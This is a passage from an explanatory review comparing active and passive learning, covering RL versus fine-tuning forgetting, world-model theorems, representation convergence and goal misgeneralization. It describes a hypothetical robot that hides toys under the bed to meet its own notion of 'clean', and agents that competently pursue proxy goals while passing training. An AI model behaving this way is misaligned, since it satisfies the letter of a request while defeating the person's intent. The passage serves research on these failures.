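*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the training data, and proposes filtering the supervised examples to narrow the gap in vision-language models. Chu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that training on the usual supervised data produces narrow habits, but poor evidence that passive training must produce them.

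### What fine-tuning erases

Training on a new task can also damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Among models that scored equally on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning had eroded them. Both methods used the same questions but different answers. For mathematics and science, the supervised answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

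Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and is right if it names any even digit. At first it answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. If it keeps its correct answers in their current proportions and drops the wrong one, the probabilities become 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". A teacher might instead train it to answer "8" every time. Both new policies are always right, but they differ in their distance from the original policy $\pi_0$:

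$$D_{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The distance is 0.22 for the first policy and 1.61 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the first method always gives the smallest distance possible for a policy whose answers are all correct. They also proved that reinforcement learning converges on the closest correct policy under simplifying conditions, which real neural networks don't generally meet.

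In an experiment with handwritten digits, the distance measured in the opposite direction, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much networks forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in language models.

Two further tests used better-matched data. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from another model trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model forgot no more than the one that supplied the answers. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In both tests, training on well-chosen answers was enough to limit forgetting, even though the learner had not produced them itself.

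Penalising mistakes did little to preserve old skills here. A form of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers preserved them about as well as one that also penalised wrong answers. Penalising wrong answers from another model gave results much like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training on answers the model was already likely to give protected the old skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how well each model preserved the original model's pattern of similarities among random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two models were about equally accurate on the new task. By this measure, the two methods left the models with different concepts. But the supervised model had learned from other models' answers, so the difference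 may come from the content of those answers rather than from who produced them.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern of forgetting in larger models. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
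|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model, so these data were not matched either. Chen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers. The models still forgot a lot when they wrote all the answers before training, but forgot little or nothing when they wrote new ones before each pass through the questions. A model's own answers seem to protect its old skills only while they resemble what it would currently write. Supervised training on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run also came close to the original run, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting.

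Chen and colleagues doubt that distance from the original model fully explains forgetting. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52. In one comparison, a small Llama model trained on its own earlier answers stayed closer to the original than one trained on a larger model's answers, yet it lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). In a simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

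### Replaying a whole training run

The closest counterpart to the paired Atari networks comes from Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved every answer that a small Qwen model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the same answers in the same order.

Repeating the original updates exactly would have produced the original weights. In practice, tiny numerical differences can arise, and repeating the updates reduced the copy's score on a mathematics test to nearly zero by step 100. Correcting for the growing difference between the models delayed the collapse to about step 600.

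The problem lies in how reinforcement learning scores an answer. It subtracts the average reward for the question, so if the original model $\pi$ is right with probability $p$, a correct answer counts as $1-p$ and a wrong one as $-p$. Let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of the original's correct answers and $\hat\pi$ the copy. Apart from a weight for each question, replaying the update pushes the copy to increase

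$$p\big[-D_{KL}(\pi^+\Vert\hat\pi)+D_{KL}(\pi\Vert\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first term draws the copy toward the original's correct answers, and the second pushes it away from the original. The second term has no effect while the two models are identical, but once they differ slightly, it widens the difference, and later updates can widen it further. A model that trains on its own fresh answers avoids this because the same model writes the answers and learns from them.

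Sheng and colleagues then dropped the rewards and trained the copy to reproduce all the answers, right and wrong. With one update per batch, its scores stayed close to the original's throughout training, and the average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four tests. Copying wrong answers did no harm because each batch came from a slightly better model than the one before, and the copy improved with it.

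The order of the batches mattered for the same reason. When the copy received them in reverse, its score on the mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest answers.

The copy didn't need most of the history to nearly match the fully trained model. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model scored 71.9 points below the fully trained one. Training the copy repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches reduced this gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model learning school mathematics needed the last 50 batches to get equally close. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers rather than learning from them.

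In both the Atari and language-model experiments, a passive learner does badly when it has to work out what to do from another agent's rewards, and much better when it copies what that agent has learned to do. Sheng and colleagues' copy also had the advantage of starting from the same weights as the original. It matched the original's scores, which suggests that a model can acquire a skill without writing its own answers, but the scores don't show whether the copy solves the problems with the same internal features.

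Copying a stronger model's answers may still leave room for improvement. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compares two ways of using such answers to train a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the answers, reached a peak accuracy of 83.2%. Reinforcement learning that combined the same number of outside answers with the model's own reached 89.5%. The second method also had extra data and a different learning rule, so the gain may not come only from the model correcting its own mistakes.

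Copying is riskier when a mistake changes the situation the learner faces next. *InfCoiL* (2026) tests this with a simulated body that handles objects. One network plans the movements and another carries them out. When the planner kept replanning from wherever the body ended up, supervised fine-tuning on recorded movements lowered average success from 63.0% to 56.2%, while online reinforcement learning raised it to 66.0%. Without replanning, supervised fine-tuning raised success slightly, from 41.2% to 42.2%. The fine-tuning data contained only the most accurate successful run out of ten for each movement, so the planner had few examples of how to recover from an error.

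## Whether active and passive systems arrive at the same concepts

Two learners can perform equally well and still use different categories. Suppose someone asks a household robot for a clean room, and the robot's nearest category is "nothing visible on the floor". On most days the difference doesn't show, but if toys cover the floor, the robot can satisfy its own category by pushing them under the bed. This is an *ontology mismatch*, because the robot's categories differ from those the person used in the request.

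If all capable learners ended up with the same categories, such mismatches would be rare, and it would matter little whether a system chose its own observations. But if categories depend on how a system learned, a robot that explored houses and a robot that learned from video might understand "clean" differently from each other and from the person.

### Translating a goal into new categories

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described how a mismatch can arise within a single system as it learns. For example, an agent might have to keep a region at a certain temperature, using a world model that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without clearly defined atoms replaces the old one, the goal loses its definite meaning, which de Blanc called an *ontological crisis*.

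The proposed solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. Let $\phi(s\mid s')$ be the probability that the new state $s'$ corresponds to the old state $s$, and let $U_{old}(s)$ be the value that the goal gave to $s$. The value of the new state is then

$$U_{new}(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U_{old}(s)$$

A good translation between two models lets either be used in place of the other. If someone translates a state from the first model into the second, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should nearly match the first model's prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

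De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five squares. The best translation between the two models, from ten runs of a search program, matched the right end of the new corridor with the right end of the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end.

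Other goals would translate less well. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if its designers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions referred to the same square in the old corridor, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

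De Blanc's method matches categories by what happens when the agent acts, so both models need the same actions and sensors. It can't directly compare a robot with a video model that has no actions, or with a person. Researchers call the broader task of finding a person's concepts in a system's world model *ontology identification*.

### What a capable agent must have learned

One reason to expect active and passive systems to learn the same concepts is that all learners in an environment face the same facts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works, however it was trained.

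They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change and that an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and always sees the complete state. A goal can require up to $n$ subgoals in order, or offer a choice between several such sequences. The agent has to achieve each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. An observer who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can then work out an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

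$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice between two incompatible results. Suppose a button turns on a lamp with some fixed probability. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent has to commit to the lamp coming on either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A capable agent commits to the more likely result. The observer can then vary the number 40 until the agent switches results, which reveals roughly how often the button works.

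For a transition with probability 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and no failures, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{100\times1}}\approx0.07$$

The estimates of two agents that meet this standard can therefore differ by at most 0.14, even if one explored the environment and the other learned from a recording. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

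Richens and colleagues tested their method for recovering an agent's world model on agents that had learned from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered world model still shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the length of the goals the agents had mastered. The agents therefore learned a usable world model without choosing their data.

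Agents that seek only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly without revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. It has to know which of two buttons is more likely to turn on the lamp, but it makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model has to be. For example, low air pressure brings rain and also moves the needle of a barometer. An agent can use the barometer to decide sensibly whether to take an umbrella, even if it doesn't know whether the needle causes the rain. But if someone intervenes by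 pushing the needle, and the agent learns of this, it needs to know that the needle doesn't cause rain to decide well.

This proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to take an umbrella, so it leaves out much of what active learners do. The causal model also need only include what influences the outcome of the agent's task, so two agents with different tasks may learn about different parts of the same world.

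Both theorems also take a list of states or variables as given. Suppose a simulated room has one state for each arrangement of its contents. Two agents could both predict every change of arrangement correctly, even if one grouped the arrangements by how dusty the shelves were and the other by what lay on the floor. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, their world models would count as nearly the same. That theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything. An agent that already sees the whole room gains nothing by turning its camera, so the theorem excludes the situations where choosing observations matters most.

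### Do networks organise what they learn in the same way?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and learn from more data, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. If this is right, large networks should learn much the same concepts whether or not they control what they observe.

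Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. An image network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For every item $i$, they found the $k=10$ nearest pictures and the 10 nearest captions, and measured the overlap:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_{image}(i)\cap N_{text}(i)|}{k}$$

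If three of a picture's ten neighbours are also among its caption's ten neighbours, the score is 0.3.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger collections. The average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the image network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model. Agreement between two image networks or two language models did not fall in this way.

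Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. Stronger language models and more detailed captions did not remove this difference.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items instead of their neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these measures exaggerate convergence. Networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance, and so do deeper networks when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to find the score unrelated items would get. Most of the apparent convergence in the whole arrangement then disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues point out that neighbours among about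 1,000 items mostly reflect broad categories, so the two findings are compatible.

The pattern was different for networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) found that better EEG networks matched language models more closely in their overall arrangement, but not consistently in their neighbours. Better EEG networks did not consistently match image networks more closely on either measure. How much convergence researchers find evidently depends on the data and the measure.

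*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), is closer to the question of control because it compares networks that receive actions. Li and colleagues trained predictors of the same design on top of several frozen image networks, in five simulated environments including a maze and a rope. In most of the environments, predictors built on two quite different image networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more like a predictor built on a third, DINOv2, during training. Agreement usually dropped when training began and then often recovered, so the predictors had not simply inherited their similarity from the image networks.

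A predictor built on ResNet, an older kind of image network, remained organised differently. It also planned worse, succeeding at a pushing task 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the DINOv2 predictor. This difference in organisation may reflect lower skill as well as a different design, although Li and colleagues found that similarity and planning success did not always go together.

All these predictors learned from recorded observations paired with the actions taken. The experiment is evidence that passive learners that know which actions were taken can converge, at least when they share a design and a task. None of these four studies compared a learner that gathered its own data with one that did not.

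### Different bodies, different categories

The argument that active and passive systems arrive at different concepts starts from biology. Koepke and colleagues cite Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world, for example, consists of temperature differences, and a bat's consists of echoes. James Gibson later argued that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives.

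A robot's hand can give it similar reasons to form its own categories. The robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) have two fingers. They can most easily pick up a cup by putting one finger inside the rim, but to pick up a box they have to open their fingers wide enough to fit around it. A system that controls such an arm benefits from distinguishing objects by whether they have a rim to grip, but a robot vacuum cleaner has no use for this distinction. Knowledge of actions can also change which places a network treats as neighbours, as in the simulated world whose opposite edges joined.

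*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents that can suffer permanent damage. It argues that such an agent needs a richer causal model of itself and its surroundings. The agent has a reason to distinguish changes it can reverse, such as taking the lid off a jar, from changes it can't, such as smashing the jar. The paper proposes a way to study this in simulated agents but reports no experiment.

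These are arguments that bodies and tasks shape categories, not that control over observations does. A passive learner trained on recordings from the two-fingered arm would have as much reason to learn about rims as a learner that controlled the arm.

### Concepts learned from language alone

Language models show how much a learner can learn without a body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting or how large a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a hand or the torso.

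The table shows the number of scales on which each model's ratings were humanlike. Xu and colleagues counted ratings on a scale as humanlike if they found no credible evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
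| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that the images caused the improvement. If they did, passive exposure to pictures was enough to make these concepts more humanlike.

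Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation implies that better data could help a passive learner. Consistent with this, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings brought their ratings much closer to people's. But the models may have learned how people use the rating scale without learning much about movement.

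All four models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The ratings also test answers about words, and a system could rate "pour" as people do without being able to pour water.

People who are blind from birth move around and handle objects like anyone else, but they never see colour and can learn almost nothing about it by touch. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They presumably learned many of these concepts from what others said. Language models have also reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives, according to work cited by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*.

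A learner can therefore acquire much of the structure of a concept from other people's descriptions, without observing the thing itself, but may still be unable to apply the concept. A person who has never seen red may know that it is associated with danger and is the colour of ripe tomatoes, but can't pick out the red towel from a pile by looking. Xu and colleagues also caution that earlier studies used narrow sets of words, such as colour words or names of objects, and may not show what language can teach about other concepts.

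### Adding actions to a model that learned from video

Assran and colleagues tested how much action data a system needs once it has learned from video. They trained a network, V-JEPA 2, to predict the features of hidden parts of video clips, using more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of recordings.

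A person gives this system a goal by showing it a picture of the desired result. The frozen network turns the picture into features $z_g$. The system then searches for the movements $a$ whose predicted result $\hat z(a)$ comes closest:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\lVert\hat z(a)-z_g\rVert_1$$

After making the first movement, the system takes a new picture and plans again. In two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, it moved the robot's hand to within 4 centimetres of a target. It could also grasp and place unfamiliar objects, though placing them required extra pictures of the intermediate stages. Its predictions were imprecise: in one example, the movement it rated best had the right direction but only about half the right length.

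The system had not chosen any of its training data. People had filmed the videos, and other people had steered the arm by remote control. Knowing which actions were taken was therefore enough for the system to learn to plan, even though it had not chosen them. Assran and colleagues also had the second network predict from its own earlier prediction and compared the result with the recording. This gave the network a limited way to correct its own errors during training without moving the arm.

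*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) used about a hundred times as much action data, 6,692 hours from 12 kinds of robot. The models' predictions and planning both improved steadily with more training compute. When a real arm had to lift or move an object, only models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the hand closed. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The larger models may distinguish held objects from loose ones more clearly, which researchers could check with a linear readout.

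The video network's passive training also limited what action data could add. Zholus and colleagues found early on that their models improved predictably with an updated version of the video network, but not with the original V-JEPA 2. The training objective also seems to matter. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study in which training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, made its features relevant to action.

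Neither project shows how action training changes a pretrained network's concepts, because both teams froze the video network. A better test would use robot training that can change all the weights of a vision-language model, which connects images with text. Researchers could measure the model's concepts before and after training by linear readout and similarity structure. They would also need to train a second copy on the same robot videos without the motor commands, since new images alone might change its concepts. Any difference between the two copies would then come from learning the motor commands.

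Testing the effect of control would require another pair of copies, one that steered the robot and one that received the first copy's recordings. Task scores would not be enough for either comparison, because two kinds of training can produce similar accuracy but very different similarity structures, as Shenfeld and colleagues found with language models.

### Which differences matter to a person giving instructions

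Mastrogiovanni (2026) argues in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* that agents with different bodies and senses, such as a person and a robot, don't need to share all their concepts, only to settle the disagreements that could change the result of their shared task.

Mastrogiovanni gives the example of two agents waiting for a moving object. Suppose that at 10 seconds the first agent estimates that the object is 2 metres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, so it should arrive at 14 seconds. At 12 seconds, the second agent estimates only that 2 seconds remain. They represent the event differently but expect it at the same time. If the object arrives at 17 seconds, the error is harmless as long as the agents only need to move together, but they will both miss the object if they have to catch it. To catch it, they need one more piece of information that ties their estimates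 to the world, such as when the object passes a landmark.

The same test applies to the request for a clean room:

| State of the room | What the person would say | Is anything visible on the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Toys on the floor | Not clean | Yes |
| Toys in their box, no rug | Clean | No |
| Toys under the bed | Not clean | No |
| Toys in their box, rug on the floor | Clean | Yes |

The robot's category works when the toys are scattered or in their box, but it fails when they are under the bed, and it might lead the robot to remove the rug. The studies of image and text models mostly found agreement on broad categories such as "toy" and "floor", but such agreement would not prevent either mistake.

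How hard the mismatch is to fix depends on what the robot already represents. If it distinguishes hidden toys from toys in their box but has attached the word "clean" to the wrong category, an explanation may be enough. If it doesn't distinguish them, it needs new training data, which another robot could have recorded. Even with the right concept, the robot still has to look under the bed to know whether this room is clean.

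Showing the robot a picture instead of using the word "clean" doesn't avoid the problem. A photograph taken from the doorway may look the same whether the toys are in a cupboard or under the bed. A system that plans by matching the photograph's features would then accept either result.

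## Which goals an agent learns from experience it gathers itself

An agent can have the right concepts and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese in a maze, and in nearly all its training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse may recognise cheese, but it can earn almost the full reward just by running to the corner. If someone later puts the cheese next to the entrance, the mouse may run past it to the corner.

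Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice in mazes like this. The true goal is to reach the cheese. Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but different behaviour in some new ones.

A mouse that gets stuck against a wall and reaches neither the cheese nor the corner also fails, but through incompetence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with calling such failures benign and the competent pursuit of an unintended objective malign. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a similar distinction, drawn by Langosco and colleagues, between how well an agent reaches its targets and whether they are the right targets. Making the mouse better at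 navigating fixes the incompetence, but it also gets a mouse that seeks the corner to the wrong place faster.

A faulty reward can produce the same run to the empty corner. If the trainers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, it would be doing what they rewarded. We can tell the two cases apart by applying the training reward to the new maze. If only reaching the cheese would be rewarded there, the reward was correct and the mouse learned the wrong goal from it.

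### How a proxy passes the test

In a *distinguishing situation*, the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Suppose the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner. This maze is distinguishing, because a corner-seeking mouse could take the other route and miss the cheese. But if the mouse happens to take the route with the cheese, it gets the full reward, and nothing in that game discourages it from seeking corners.

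Training never finds a perfect policy, so trainers have to accept one that falls slightly short of the best possible reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall they tolerate and $\alpha$ the share of training situations that are distinguishing. Assume that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and that a corner-seeking mouse never gets the cheese in a distinguishing maze. It then loses 1 in a share $\alpha$ of mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is $\alpha$. It passes if

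$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

If the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of training mazes, a mouse that seeks the corner falls 2% short of the possible reward. It passes when the tolerance is 3%. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of mazes after training, the same mouse earns 5% of the possible reward.

If distinguishing mazes make up 20% of training, a mouse that always prefers the corner has a shortfall of 20% and fails. A mouse that only sometimes prefers the corner can still pass. If it misses the cheese in a fraction $f$ of distinguishing mazes, its shortfall is $0.2f$, which is within the tolerance as long as $f$ is at most 15%. For example, it could ignore cheese in one part of the maze.

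Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result for any goals whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that a proxy-following policy can pass, but whether training will produce one also depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

### Training where the agent does worst

One remedy is to give the mouse more of the mazes it handles badly. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze $m$ and what the current policy $\pi$ earns there:

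$$G(\pi;m)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';m)-V(\pi;m)$$

In *regret-based training*, a second program, called the adversary, searches for mazes with high regret and trains the mouse on them. A corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. This method doesn't require identifying the corner as the proxy.

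If the mouse sees the whole maze, the perfect policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within 3% of the best possible result against the adversary therefore has a regret of at most 0.03 in any maze the adversary could have chosen, however rare that maze was in the original mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and regret-based training in three games, the first of which was the corner game. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. During training there were usually three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key, but in the test there were ten keys and three chests.

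Ordinary training drew mazes at random from a fixed mix. In the corner and key games, it produced the wrong goal unless distinguishing mazes made up at least about 10% of the mix. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Below these levels, the mice still did well in ordinary mazes and kept achieving the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they were competent but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game, so the necessary share evidently varies a great deal between tasks.

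In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the original mix. The most capable version changed existing mazes to make similar ones and used an exact calculation of the best possible reward. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested. When it could also move the cheese away from the corner, it worked even if the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes.

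The exact calculation is possible only because the games are simple. A more realistic method estimates the best possible reward from the highest reward the mouse has ever earned in that maze. In the key game, mice rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the adversary underestimated how much reward they were missing. With this estimate, the version that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training.

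All these methods require the trainers to create distinguishing situations and reward the mouse correctly in them. Outside a simulation, the trainers may be unable to do one or both.

### When the agent chooses the situations

Regret-based training already lets the mouse's failures affect which mazes it sees, but an outside program chooses the mazes, and it always picks ones where the mouse falls short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test what happens when the agent chooses for itself, so predictions about that case are inferred from the theorem.

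Suppose each game starts between two doors, and the cheese is always in the corner behind the left door but never in the corner behind the right. A mouse that has already learned to run to the corner gets a reward of 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right, so it learns from ordinary reward to go left. If it picks a door at random in 4% of games and goes left in the rest, it goes through the right door in 2% of games. Its shortfall is 2%, which is within the tolerance of 3%, so it can keep its proxy goal of running to the corner.

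If the mouse had chosen doors at random throughout, half of its games would have been distinguishing. Seeking reward reduced that share to 2% because the mouse could improve its score either by learning to find the cheese or by avoiding the games in which it did badly. An adversary would have prevented it from avoiding those games.

Curiosity might reopen it, because a mouse that gets an extra reward for visiting places it has rarely been would return to the right door. If this raised the share to 20%, a mouse that always ran to the corner would no longer pass.

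But satisfying curiosity doesn't always reduce regret. After enough visits, the mouse may correctly predict that the corner behind the right door is empty. A reward for learning progress then falls to zero, although the mouse still misses every piece of cheese and its regret remains 1. Curiosity would help only if it lasted long enough for the mouse to find the cheese and learn to seek it. A screen of static could also draw some curious agents away from both doors.

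Seeking reward does not always narrow an agent's experience. If the cheese behind the right door were three times as large, a mouse that had found it once would have a reason to go back. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent in a maze that pursued a single unreachable goal. It eventually explored the entire maze and ended up wandering at random.

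The corner-seeking mouse's wrong goal does little harm while the mouse can choose its door, because it chooses the left one, where the cheese is in the corner. The goal causes trouble when someone locks that door and the mouse has to go where the cheese may not be in the corner. An agent's good record in situations it chose is therefore weak evidence about what it will do in situations that other people choose. A passive learner trained on a recording of the mouse's games would have the same problem, since 98% of the recording would come from behind the left door.

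### Exploration and performance in new places

Several experiments have tested whether agents that explore more cope better with new situations. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) used a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the bottom right. Arriving earned 2 points, and every other move cost 0.04. The best route was four moves along the bottom row, which earned $2-3\times0.04=1.88$. In the test, the agent started in the top left corner, so the best route took eight moves.

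One agent usually took the action it rated highest and sometimes took a random one. The other took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the action's total future reward, $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried that action in that square, and $c$ sets how strongly it prefers untested actions. After 100 steps, the second term is about $2.1c$ for an action the agent has tried once and $0.3c$ for one it has tried 50 times.

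Both agents soon found the best route in training. From the new starting square, the first agent did badly and its results varied widely over 100 runs, while the second reliably found the best route. The bottom row contains only five of the 25 squares, so an agent can master the training task without learning much about the rest of the grid.

We can't infer the first agent's goal from its failure, which was ordinary incompetence. The agent kept a separate table entry for every square and action, so nothing it learned in one square carried over directly to similar ones. Its estimates were therefore poor in squares it had seldom visited, and exploration corrected them.

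Jiang and colleagues found a similar benefit in larger tests. On Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, an agent that sought out situations where its estimates were uncertain had almost three times the median score of an earlier agent of the same general type. It ignored uncertainty from chance events, which more data could not reduce. Agents that sought out both kinds of uncertainty did much worse. In Crafter, a survival game, changing only the exploration method of an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so this second result concerns how efficiently the agent learns across many worlds.

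*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why exploration might also help in places an agent could never have visited. The training grid was shaped like a cross, with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks started in a different arm and had its own background colour. An agent that always took the best route therefore saw the red background, for example, only when it had to move down, so it could learn to choose its direction by colour instead of position.

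An exploring agent could move between the tips of the arms, which let it enter every arm with every background. Background colour then no longer predicted the right direction. An ordinary agent failed on new background colours, while one trained from all the reachable squares succeeded. This supports the idea that exploration can increase the share of situations in which a right rule and a wrong one lead to different actions.

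But a separate policy did the exploring for the successful agent, moving it around for a random number of steps at the start of each game. The agent then took over and learned only from what followed. It benefited from more varied starting positions, which an experimenter could also have supplied.

Weltevrede and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, measured how well their agents performed. An agent that picks directions by colour will make mistakes on a new background, but those mistakes don't show that it is competently pursuing another goal. To learn which of two goals an agent prefers, researchers need to observe what it chooses when it could achieve either one.

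### Goals that survive later training

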